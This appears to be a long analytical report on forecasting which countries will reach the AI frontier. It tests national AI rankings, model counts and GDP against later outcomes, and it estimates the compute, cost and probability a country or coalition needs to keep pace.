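Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how national conditions affect the profits from a data centre. They estimated the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site over 12 years in ten countries, using construction costs, taxes, electricity prices, expected revenue and the time needed to start operating. In the United States, the site would be worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would remove.

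| Change to the American site | Loss of value (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Typical state tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with 60 per cent passed on to buyers | 172 |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it opens. Electricity typically takes less than 10 per cent of revenue, so its price, which makes up half of BCG's energy score, matters less than how soon a company can get connected.

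Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 22 months to start operating in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians based on completed and announced projects, excluding early planning. In the model, the UAE ranks first for profitability, the United States second and Germany last.

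Small changes in timing reorder the countries, much as small changes in weights reorder an index. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second. A prolonged war in the Gulf could drop the UAE to sixth.

The ranking has so far matched model development poorly. Two of its top five countries (the United States and Canada) had a model in Microsoft's top 200, compared with three of its bottom five (France, South Korea and the United Kingdom). The ranking is based on estimates of where companies will find it profitable to build data centres next, so this is not a fair test of it. But a company can train an American model in a UAE data centre, so even a perfect forecast of data centre locations would not identify whose models will be trained there.

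### Strategies, laws and public money

Institutions are harder to measure than chips or megawatts, so analysts often count government strategies, laws and spending. Stanford HAI takes its record of national AI strategies largely from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that also scores governments' readiness to use AI. The readiness scores concern adoption by public services, and a country can score well without having an AI developer of its own. Stanford HAI warns that its record shows what governments intend, not how well they have carried it out.

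Canada, China and the UAE all published national AI plans in 2017, early enough for the plans to have had an effect. Eight years later, China was 5.3 months behind the frontier on Microsoft's measure and Canada was 7.8 months behind, but the UAE had no model in the top 200. Canada already had some of the world's leading researchers when it wrote its plan, and wanted to keep them. Its plan therefore came after its success in research but before its success in building models.

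More recent strategies are even less informative. More than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, many of them responding to progress elsewhere. As more countries publish a strategy, having one distinguishes them less.

The number of AI laws a country passes does not consistently track its success in AI. Among the G20 countries, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, South Korea 17 and China one. China regulates AI largely through administrative rules, such as its 2025 requirement to label AI-generated content, and a count of laws excludes these rules.

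Public spending is a better predictor in principle, since it can pay for chips and salaries. Stanford HAI found that European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Germany spent more than France, but France has Mistral and Germany had no model on Microsoft's list. The US government spent $20.4 billion over the same 12 years, and private investors put 14 times that amount into American AI in 2025 alone.

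Governments have also paid for computing directly. By 2025, Europe and Central Asia had 44 AI supercomputers with public backing, up from three in 2018, while North America had 41 and China 85. Europe's slight lead over North America again has little to do with where frontier models come from. Private companies own most of the world's large clusters.

Private investment does much better at identifying the leader, but it underrates China. CFR gives 2024 figures of $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, which make China look more like Britain than like a close rival of the United States. Chinese government funding makes up some of the difference. CFR cites an estimate of $900 billion over a decade for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined, but a proper comparison of the two countries requires knowing how much of that went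 to AI.

### The United Arab Emirates and Singapore

If good policy were enough, the UAE and Singapore should be among the first countries to join the frontier. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the UAE and 63.4 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in early 2026, the two highest shares in the world. The United States ranked twenty-first, with 31.3 per cent. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymous data about the use of its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access.

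The UAE's government appointed a minister for AI as early as October 2017, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the lead of countries like the UAE to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. That explanation is plausible, but it is drawn from countries that already lead. A proper test would also look at countries that made the same investments and still have low adoption.

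Other factors also affect adoption. The share of people in South Korea who use AI rose from 30.7 to 37.1 per cent in a single quarter, and Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. Foreign developers made many of those improvements, so adoption can jump without any change in a country's institutions.

Neither the UAE nor Singapore was among the seven countries with models in Microsoft's top 200. Both have built models, including the UAE's Falcon series and Singapore's SEA-LION, but Stanford HAI describes the footprint of such regional efforts as limited. Microsoft, quoted in NE Herald's *The AI boom is real*, described the UAE's models as not yet at the frontier.

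Academic research does not explain the difference. AI World singles out a university in Abu Dhabi and two in Singapore for their contributions to NeurIPS 2025. Singapore also has almost twice as many AI researchers per person as the United States, and the UAE can open a data centre faster than any other country in Phillips-Robins's model. One or both of these countries should do well on most of the predictors forecasters favour, at least when measured per person.

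The UAE and Singapore most obviously lack size. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, which is more than half of either country's annual GDP of a little over $500 billion. A leading training run cost about $0.5 billion that year, or a tenth of a per cent of either country's GDP. Both could afford one large run, but not the many experiments, failed attempts and competing companies that surround such runs in the United States.

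### Institutions as the deeper cause

The argument for institutions is that laws, universities, capital markets and officials determine how many chips, researchers and megawatts a country has. It does not depend on strategies or readiness scores. Brookings makes a version of this argument about China, treating "cultural and structural conditions" as more central to the contest with the United States than chips and subsidies.

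Data centres provide good evidence that institutions matter. Servers cost roughly the same everywhere and make up most of the expense, so differences in building time come largely from permits, grid queues and other rules. In June 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". By December, the Texas site was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

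Differences within countries support the same conclusion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that American projects move quickly in places such as Texas but not in California, and that a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland but can take five or more elsewhere in Britain. Places within each country share a national government, a currency and access to the same chips, so the comparison rules out many other explanations.

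The argument extends to talent and compute. Visa rules influence whether researchers come and stay, and universities determine how many a country trains. Investors decide which developers can buy chips years before making a profit, and export controls limit which countries can buy the best ones. If all this is right, a regression that controls for chips, researchers and electricity will show no effect of institutions even if institutions caused all three. Economists had the same problem with revolutions, which no longer seemed to affect growth once they controlled for investment.

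Leaving out the other predictors shows whether institutions alone can identify the successful countries, and so far they cannot. The United States and China have very different courts, capital markets and forms of government, but both are near the top in advanced AI. In the French agency's index, government effectiveness has the second-largest weight, and China ranks nineteenth. Norway, Singapore and Switzerland have highly regarded institutions but no model on Microsoft's list.

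A defender of institutional predictors could argue that the only feature that matters is the ability to quickly put a great deal of money, electricity and talent behind a few developers. Venture capital does this in the United States, and the state does some of it in China. South Korea's model project is a smaller example. This explanation fits the known cases well, but anyone could have devised it after seeing them, and no one measured this ability in advance.

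Months to first operation is the closest available measure of this ability, and the UAE ranks first on it. The UAE is a useful test because it has speed, capital and power but few researchers and a small economy. If its own developers come within a few months of the frontier, the case for institutions as a predictor will be much stronger. If its data centres mostly run American companies' models instead, institutions will have predicted where the chips are installed but not who builds the models.

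## Would earlier rankings have picked the right countries?

Some forecasts can already be tested, although it will take years to learn whether the United Arab Emirates can turn data centres into frontier models. Two well-known rankings describe countries as they stood in 2023, so we can compare those rankings with the models the countries had by 2025. Index-makers rarely publish this kind of out-of-sample test.

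### Two rankings and seven countries

We test earlier rankings against Microsoft's list of the seven countries that had a model among the world's top 200 in 2025. Each ranking's score is the number of its top seven countries that appear on the list.

The 2023 Global AI Index does well, with six of Microsoft's seven countries in its top seven. Its top seven were the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Israel. Microsoft's list has France instead of Singapore. Seven countries drawn at random from the 62 in the index would include 0.8 of Microsoft's seven on average (7 × 7 / 62), and six or more about once in 1.3 million draws.

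Stanford's index did slightly worse. Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking* ranks the top seven on 2023 data as the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea. Five of these match. Seven countries drawn at random from the 36 would include 1.4 matches on average, and five or more about once in a thousand draws. Canada and Israel are missing, and extending the picks to ten places doesn't add them, because the next three were Germany, Japan and Singapore.

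Stanford published that ranking in November 2024, only a year before Microsoft's report, yet it did not beat Tortoise's. The next edition, built on 2024 data, did even worse, with only four of its top seven countries matching Microsoft's. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) reports India in third place and South Korea in fourth, and Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* lists the United Kingdom, Singapore and Spain next. Just 1.2 points separated South Korea in fourth place from the United Arab Emirates in eighth, so a small change of method could have produced different picks.

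Tortoise's sixth match also depends on its method. Campello and colleagues recalculated the 2023 ranking in several ways, including two that correct for overlap between dimensions and three that use completely random weights. In all five, Germany replaces Israel in the top seven, which leaves five matches.

The percentage of countries classified correctly would make all of these forecasts look better than they are. Tortoise's top seven classifies 60 of 62 countries correctly, or 97 per cent, but a forecaster who predicted no leading model anywhere would have been right about 55, or 89 per cent.

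### Forecasts that need no index

Random draws are easy to beat because they can include countries without an AI industry, which nobody would have picked. A persistence baseline, which predicts that countries already near the frontier will be near it later, is harder to beat, and anyone could have made it from published counts of models.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts the significant machine-learning systems that each country produced in 2022. The United States had 16, the United Kingdom eight, China three, and Canada and Germany two each. Several countries had one each, so they tied for the last two of the seven places. This baseline would have got between four and six countries right, depending on how a forecaster broke the tie. The report also counts the people who worked on those systems, which gives a clear top seven: the United States (285),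 the United Kingdom (139), China (49), Canada (21), Israel (13), Sweden (8) and Germany (7). That ranking would have got five right.

A year later the counts were larger and the tie disappeared. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the United States produced 61 notable models in 2023, China 15, France eight, Germany five, and Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom four each. Six of these seven countries match the indicator's picks. This indicator has less than 4 per cent of the weight in Stanford's composite index, but used alone it would have predicted the leading countries better than the whole index.

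The simplest forecast is a ranking by GDP. The seven largest economies in 2022 were the United States, China, Japan, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and France, and four of them are on Microsoft's list.

The last column of the table shows how the same forecasts score against a second outcome, the seven places that Stanford HAI credits with notable models in 2025. Hong Kong replaces Israel on that list.

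| Forecast | Matches with Microsoft's seven | Missed | False alarms | Matches with the second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index, 2023 | 6 | France | Singapore | 5 |
| Stanford's index, 2023 data | 5 | Canada, Israel | India, UAE | 5 |
| Stanford's index, 2024 data | 4 | Canada, France, Israel | India, Singapore, Spain | 4 |
| Authors of significant systems, 2022 | 5 | France, South Korea | Germany, Sweden | 4 |
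| Notable models, 2023 | 6 | South Korea | Germany | 5 |
| Largest economies, 2022 | 4 | Canada, Israel, South Korea | Germany, India, Japan | 4 |

On the first outcome, the Global AI Index ties with a simple count of models. On the second, the top three forecasts each get five countries right. Neither composite index clearly beats the persistence baseline, and the GDP ranking is only one or two countries behind the best forecast.

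The persistence baseline has weaknesses too. Its score depends on which models one counts. For 2023, Stanford HAI also published a tally of foundation models (large general-purpose ones), with 109 for the United States, 20 for China, eight for the United Kingdom, four for the United Arab Emirates and three for Canada. Of the four countries tied for the next two places, only Israel is on Microsoft's list, so the baseline would have scored four or five. France had one foundation model on this tally and eight notable models on the other. Britain's count of notable models halved between 2022 and 2023 while China's rose fivefold, which suggests that such small numbers are noisy.

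### What the indices added

An index is useful if it identifies countries that the model counts would have left out. Four such countries appeared in the top seven of the Tortoise or Stanford index: Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. Only South Korea had a model in the top 200 two years later.

Both indices succeeded here, but this may be weaker evidence about talent or infrastructure than it seems. Stanford HAI warned that its count of foundation models may have under-reported South Korea and China. The Korean company Naver had trained a very large language model as early as 2021, so a more complete count might have included South Korea from the start.

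France was the opposite case. Mistral, the company behind its place on the list, was founded in April 2023, too late to affect most of the data in that year's Global AI Index. The count of notable models reflected Mistral within a year because it measures output directly, while an index made of many slower indicators would take longer to change.

The two approaches were more accurate together than either was alone. Five countries are in both Tortoise's top seven and the top seven by notable models in 2023, and all five are on Microsoft's list. Four more are in only one top seven (Singapore and South Korea in Tortoise's, France and Germany in the one by notable models), and two of them are on Microsoft's list. Agreement between an index and a baseline may therefore justify more confidence in a prediction, but this pattern was found after the fact in nine countries.

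### The order below the top two

Every forecast in the table includes the United States and China, which were easy to predict. The Global AI Index and the 2023 model count each get four of the remaining five right, Stanford's index on 2023 data gets three, and GDP gets two.

Putting those countries in the right order is harder. Tortoise ranked Britain first, then Canada, South Korea and Israel. Microsoft's lags put South Korea first, at 5.9 months, then Britain, Canada and Israel. Of the six pairs among the four countries, Tortoise ordered four correctly. A random ordering would do at least as well 37 per cent of the time. One of the four correct pairs, Britain and Canada, also depends on a difference of only a tenth of a month.

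On 2023 data, Stanford's index ranked Britain ahead of France and France ahead of South Korea. Microsoft measured the reverse order, with the shortest lag for South Korea, then France, then Britain. Among the five matches in Stanford's ranking, every correctly ordered pair includes the United States or China.

The count of notable models does better here. France had eight in 2023, while Britain, Canada and Israel had four each, and in 2025 France was closer to the frontier than any of the three. But those three are tied and the count doesn't include South Korea, so it ranks only three pairs of countries correctly.

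Under a stricter definition of success, only the United States, China and South Korea qualify, because only they were within six months of the frontier on Microsoft's measure. All four forecasts would have been right about the United States and China, the obvious picks, but would have missed South Korea. The third pick would have been Singapore on Tortoise's ranking, Britain on Stanford's, France on the model count and Japan on GDP.

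That miss matters more because South Korean developers made progress in 2026. By August, South Korea ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. The closest any ranking in the table came was fourth, in Stanford's edition built on 2024 data. The number of matches doesn't change, because South Korea was already on the list.

### One test with seven successes

The comparison shows that national rankings and model counts are far better than chance at separating the few countries with serious AI developers from the many without. GDP is also better than chance, but by less. A foreign ministry could have used almost any of these measures to make a shortlist in 2023.

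This comparison can't establish which forecast is best. Scores of five and six differ by only one country, and a single company can decide whether a country makes the list. Without AI21 Labs, Israel would probably have dropped off the list and the Global AI Index would have lost a match. If one method found six in seven of the successful countries in the long run and another found five in seven, reliably detecting the difference would take about 125 successful countries per method, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Testing both methods on the same countries would reduce that number, but it would still be far more than seven.

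The test also makes the forecasts look better than they were, because it takes seven picks to match the seven places on Microsoft's list, and nobody in 2023 knew there would be seven. A forecaster who took the top five countries in Tortoise's ranking would have had four right and missed three. One who took the top ten would still have had only six right, with Germany, Switzerland and Finland joining Singapore as false alarms.

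The results also don't show which components of an index predict later success. The rankings include past research and commercial success along with inputs such as infrastructure, so a high score may simply reflect that leading countries tend to stay ahead. The forecasts cover only two years, about the time it takes to build a large data centre, and governments that buy chips or redraw alliances usually care about a much longer period.

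### Jeffrey Ding's index of 2018

Testing over longer horizons requires older forecasts, and few of those scored enough countries to be useful. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ding (2018) proposed an "AI Potential Index" that estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities. Ding scored only the United States and China, on four equally weighted drivers of AI progress. Each driver's score is the average of one to three measures, each a country's percentage share of a world total.

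| Driver | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Companies; investment; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

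News coverage turned this into a statement about quality, as in the Axios headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018). The index measures shares of resources, so scores of 17 for China and 33 for the U.S. mean that China had about half the U.S. share of the resources Ding thought mattered.

The United States did go on to lead, with China second, but this is a very weak test because a coin toss would order two countries correctly half the time. Among the separate drivers, the gap was widest in hardware, where the United States led by about eight to one. Later measures of compute that cover AI chips put its lead at between four and 13 to one. China led on data, and Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that China would benefit most from AI because data was the ultimate driver. Ding calculated that China was 14.5 points ahead on data and a total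 of 76.1 points behind on the other drivers, so data would have to count for about five times as much as each of the others for the two countries to tie. The American lead since then is some evidence against giving data, or at least the number of mobile phone users, that much weight.

Ding's choice of hardware measure also affected the scores. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers and the United States had 168. If the index had used those shares for hardware, China would have scored about 24 and the United States about 29, instead of 17 and 33. Ding noted doubts about whether traditional supercomputers would matter much for AI and had good reason to leave them out. But someone else could have included them in good faith and forecast a near tie.

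Start-up funding was an especially unreliable commercial indicator. A forecaster in 2018 who relied on the latest year of funding data would have wrongly picked China as the leader. China received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 per cent the year before, while the United States received 38 per cent. By 2024, American private investment in AI was almost 12 times China's.

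Ding called the index a rough guess and its measures imperfect, and suggested changing its weights to explore scenarios. The Global AI Index came with a bolder prediction in 2019, that China would overtake the United States by 2029. China had not done so by late 2026, but the prediction can still come true.

### Forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have spent decades on the similar problem of predicting which countries will acquire nuclear weapons. As with advanced AI, few countries have succeeded, the candidate predictors are national statistics such as income, industrial capacity and alliances, and governments use the predictions to decide which countries to supply and which to restrict.

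Expert forecasts of nuclear proliferation have a poor record. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, most of them too pessimistic. The best-known example is President Kennedy's warning in 1963 that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. At the end of that decade, between five and eight nations had them.

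That range reflects the difficulty of saying which countries had nuclear weapons at the time. India tested a device in 1974 but took years to build usable weapons, Israel has never confirmed that it has any, and South Africa was still assembling its first. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) put this first among five serious problems with statistical studies of the subject. The dates when programmes began and ended are ambiguous, yet researchers seldom checked whether their findings held when the dates were coded differently. Second, the studies overlooked causes such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and used poor stand-ins for other concepts. Montgomery and Sagan also criticised researchers for choosing datasets out of convenience and cautioned against rushing the results into policy.

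CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that, with few cases of successful proliferation, reinterpreting, adding or removing a handful of events can change the substantive finding. The equivalent coding question for AI is whether Google DeepMind's models count as British.

In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested the proposed predictors of nuclear proliferation with cross-validation and with extreme bounds analysis, which economists had used to test predictors of economic growth. Some variables helped explain the cases used to fit the models, but overall the models predicted the cases left out poorly.

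The comparison with AI is imperfect. AI forecasters have a better record of outcomes, because anyone can test a published model while nuclear programmes are secret. But a nuclear weapon is a fixed target that a state reaches once, whereas a country can reach the AI frontier and fall behind within months. The chips and researchers that were enough to get there one year may not be enough the next.

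### Significant variables that forecast badly

Civil wars are much more common than nuclear weapons programmes, so studies of them have thousands of observations, usually one for each country in each year. Prediction was still difficult with that much data. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the significance of each variable in two of the most influential statistical models of civil war with its contribution to forecasts. The two often differed, and clearly significant variables could add little or nothing to the models' forecasts.

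An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a war starts in 2 per cent of country-years with some trait and in 1 per cent of those without it, and a researcher has 5,000 country-years of each kind. The difference of one percentage point has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so it is about four standard errors from zero, which is very strong by the usual standard. Yet anyone who predicted a war wherever the trait was present would be wrong 98 times in 100. If the researcher paired each war with each peaceful year, as the previous section paired successful and unsuccessful countries, and used the trait to pick out the war, about 58 per cent of the picks would be right, compared with 50 per cent for a useless predictor.

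The AI rankings have almost the reverse problem. Too few countries succeed for most predictors to reach significance, but a forecast that the current leaders will still lead in two years is usually right. Both problems are reasons to judge a predictor by how much it improves a forecast that already includes the obvious variables. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke argued that, without out-of-sample tests, researchers were unlikely to get far beyond naming income per person and population as the main causes of civil war. Multiplying those two variables gives GDP, which identified four of Microsoft's seven countries for AI.

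## How could such forecasts be made more reliable?

A forecaster can estimate the chips, money, power and staff that a frontier model will need at a given date, then ask which countries could supply all of them. This avoids having to infer how much each predictor matters from a few dozen countries and a handful of past successes. The forecaster must still make assumptions about how fast the requirements will grow. These can also be wrong, but readers can see and change them.

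### What a model needs

The number of chips for one training run follows from simple arithmetic:

chips = total calculations / (peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training)

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to take more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training runs last about 100 days and achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the chips' peak speed. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, so a 100-day run of that size would need 29,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 58,000 at 20 per cent. The 1,000 B200 chips that South Korea's government promised its three chosen teams would need more than three years to do the same run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

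*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of that of MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A government that budgeted only for the final run would have about a tenth to a quarter of the compute it needed. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

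Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware 47 to 67 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

The chips a country can get also affect how much power and money it needs. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips provides about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and has a capital cost of $6.4 billion. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the least of the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Matching that would take seven or eight sites like Horinger, with 1.3 gigawatts of power and $49 billion in capital.

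The level of capability being forecast matters as much as the calculations. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that a usable model well short of the frontier costs $8 million to $14 million to train on H100s, which Brazil or Mexico could afford. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a determined state can always build last year's model. Suppose a leading run costs $1 billion today, that cost rises 3.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. Last year's leading run would have cost about $290 million, and matching its capability now would take a final run costing about $95 million.

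A country could also start from an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated that the best of these were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so a forecaster who defines near-frontier as within six months has to decide whether an adapted foreign model counts.

### Counting the models above a threshold

Epoch AI used similar arithmetic to forecast how many notable models would pass a given level of training compute. The researchers projected each year's largest training run from investment in hardware, the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then estimated how many notable models developers would release and how many would come close to the largest run in compute, and distributed the rest according to the historical pattern. They produced three scenarios by varying the investment and the two counts.

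| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 calculations by 2027 | Models above it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI also checked its projections against a physical limit. The first versions implied more electricity demand in 2030 than seemed possible, so the researchers cut investment in the median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion. They also tested the method on past data, and its estimates of the 2024 counts were off by an average of five models using data up to 2022 and 8.5 using data up to 2019. Few of the national rankings come with either kind of check.

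The median scenario assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year. Stanford HAI reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although later additions to the list may change that. The method also counts models without assigning them to countries, so a national forecast still requires someone to judge which countries' developers could pay for the runs.

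### Pooling resources while the frontier moves

Abecassis and colleagues made such a judgement when they proposed that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, assuming that costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the average since 2016. Since 2020, costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the 2028 run would cost $20.6 billion.

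If final runs take the same share of research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole programme would cost $29 billion to $69 billion at the slower rate and $91 billion to $214 billion at the faster one. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a higher figure of about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay.

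Chip counts show the same sensitivity. Abecassis and colleagues expect five planned EU "gigafactories" to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If every chip matches a B200, the five sites would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. But OpenAI had about 1.7 million at that date, and its compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. The table compares the five sites with OpenAI at the end of 2027. The last column uses the compute-only formula from the section on compute and assumes that the compute required for a given capability falls tenfold a year.

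| Yearly growth in OpenAI's compute | OpenAI's compute, end of 2027 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Gigafactories as a share of OpenAI | Predicted lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 72% | 2 |
| Twofold | 7.0 | 18% | 7 |
| Threefold | 15.7 | 8% | 9 |
| Fourfold | 27.9 | 4% | 10 |

Faster growth greatly reduces the coalition's share but lengthens the lag much less, because a fast-growing leader passed the coalition's level of compute more recently. A pooled project could plausibly come within 12 months of the frontier but would probably miss a six-month cut-off. If the requirement falls threefold a year instead of tenfold, the lag in the last row becomes 15 months. OpenAI spends about half its compute on serving users. A coalition might not have to do this, which would shorten its lag by about two months.

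These figures are optimistic for the coalition because they are based on all five sites opening on time and working on a single project. They also cover only one point in time. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute and the coalition bought nothing more, the lag would grow by four or five months a year. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

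Besides money, the coalition needs American cooperation and agreement among its own members. Its chips would come mostly from American companies, and Leicht adds that its engineers would need American coding agents, at least at first. The American government could withhold both. If a project needed five members and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of going ahead. Brookings cites France's initial opposition to the EU's joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, as a sign of how divided Europe is.

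### Europe's share of compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2026, applies the requirements approach to a whole region. It adds up existing and announced AI data centres and projects that European capacity will rise from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise from 5 per cent now to 8 per cent in 2028, but fall back to just above 5 per cent in 2031 because other regions are building too. The forecast suggests that Europe could aim for 15 per cent with a much more ambitious policy.

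The forecast assumes that companies complete most announced projects and that growth in world capacity slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, for a total of about 370 gigawatts. If companies built only half of the European projects and the chips went elsewhere, Europe's share would be about 3 per cent. By the forecast's own estimate, chipmaking machines could in theory support 780 to 870 gigawatts of new capacity between 2026 and 2031. At that pace, Europe's 21 gigawatts would be 2 to 3 per cent of the total.

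A region that keeps a steady share of world compute may still fall behind the leading AI companies. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives an illustration in which the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so the two companies' share doubles in two and a half years. Over that time, the compute of a region with a constant 5 per cent share would halve relative to theirs. Much of the capacity in Europe may also serve American companies.

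### Forecasting companies instead of countries

A country reaches the frontier if at least one of its developers does. A forecaster can therefore estimate each company's chances and combine them:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (chance that all of them fail)

Suppose a country has three developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of keeping pace. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one keeps pace is about 27 per cent.

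Companies in one country usually depend on the same export rules, electricity grid and investors. In the next table, no company can succeed unless some shared condition, such as access to foreign chips, is favourable. Each company's overall chance of success is 10 per cent in every row.

| Chance that the shared condition turns out well | Each company's chance if it does | Chance that at least one succeeds |
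|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row the companies succeed or fail together, so having three is no better than having one. Rivalry can have the opposite effect, because one company's gain can reduce another's chances. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which improves Anthropic's prospects and may reduce xAI's. If only one of the three companies could ever succeed, the country's chance would be 30 per cent.

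Company forecasts use information that national totals obscure. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. There are also more companies than successful countries, so researchers could estimate how often a developer that is six months behind the frontier is still within six months of it a year later.

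But a list of existing companies leaves out future ones. A forecast for France made in March 2023 would have omitted Mistral. The formula can include a term for newcomers. If a country's one developer has a 20 per cent chance and a newcomer has 5 per cent, the country's chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24 per cent. The newcomer's chance is a guess, though past newcomers give some guidance.

Companies can also leave. Forster (2026), in *Canada's place at the AI frontier*, describes how Canadian research shaped the industry while the biggest developers grew up abroad. A forecast for Canada therefore needs to estimate both the chance that Canadian researchers start a successful company and the chance that it stays. The forecast also depends on how success is defined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as boundary cases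 because the estimated compute of Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere falls below its threshold for frontier developers. Microsoft compared test results instead and put both countries within eight months of the frontier.

### Predicting from related strengths

Economists also forecast what a country will do next from the skills it already has, because countries tend to move into activities that use those skills. For example, a country that exports one kind of precision instrument is more likely to start exporting another. Two studies from 2026 applied this idea to AI.

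In *Mapping AI Economic Complexity*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied exports of 103 goods that support AI, including memory chips and equipment for inspecting semiconductors. They say a country specialises in a product if the product makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports. They call two products related if the same countries tend to specialise in both. They rate a country's potential as high if the goods it does not yet specialise in are complex and closely related to the ones it does.

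Across 141 economies, those with higher potential in 2007–2011 tended to have a larger rise in the share of AI-related goods in their exports by 2019–2023 (coefficient 0.16, standard error 0.06). Potential did not reliably predict how many of these goods a country would specialise in or how complex its specialised exports would become. The first result would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing three outcomes, but Moon and colleagues did not test their predictions on countries left out of the estimate.

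Exports of AI hardware are also a poor guide to which countries build AI models. Japan led the 2023 ranking of existing strengths, followed by China, Germany, the United States and Taiwan, but only two of those five had a model on Microsoft's list. The ranking almost entirely reflected the number of goods in which a country specialised (correlation 0.997), so the complexity measure added little. Moon and colleagues say their results are not a validated forecast.

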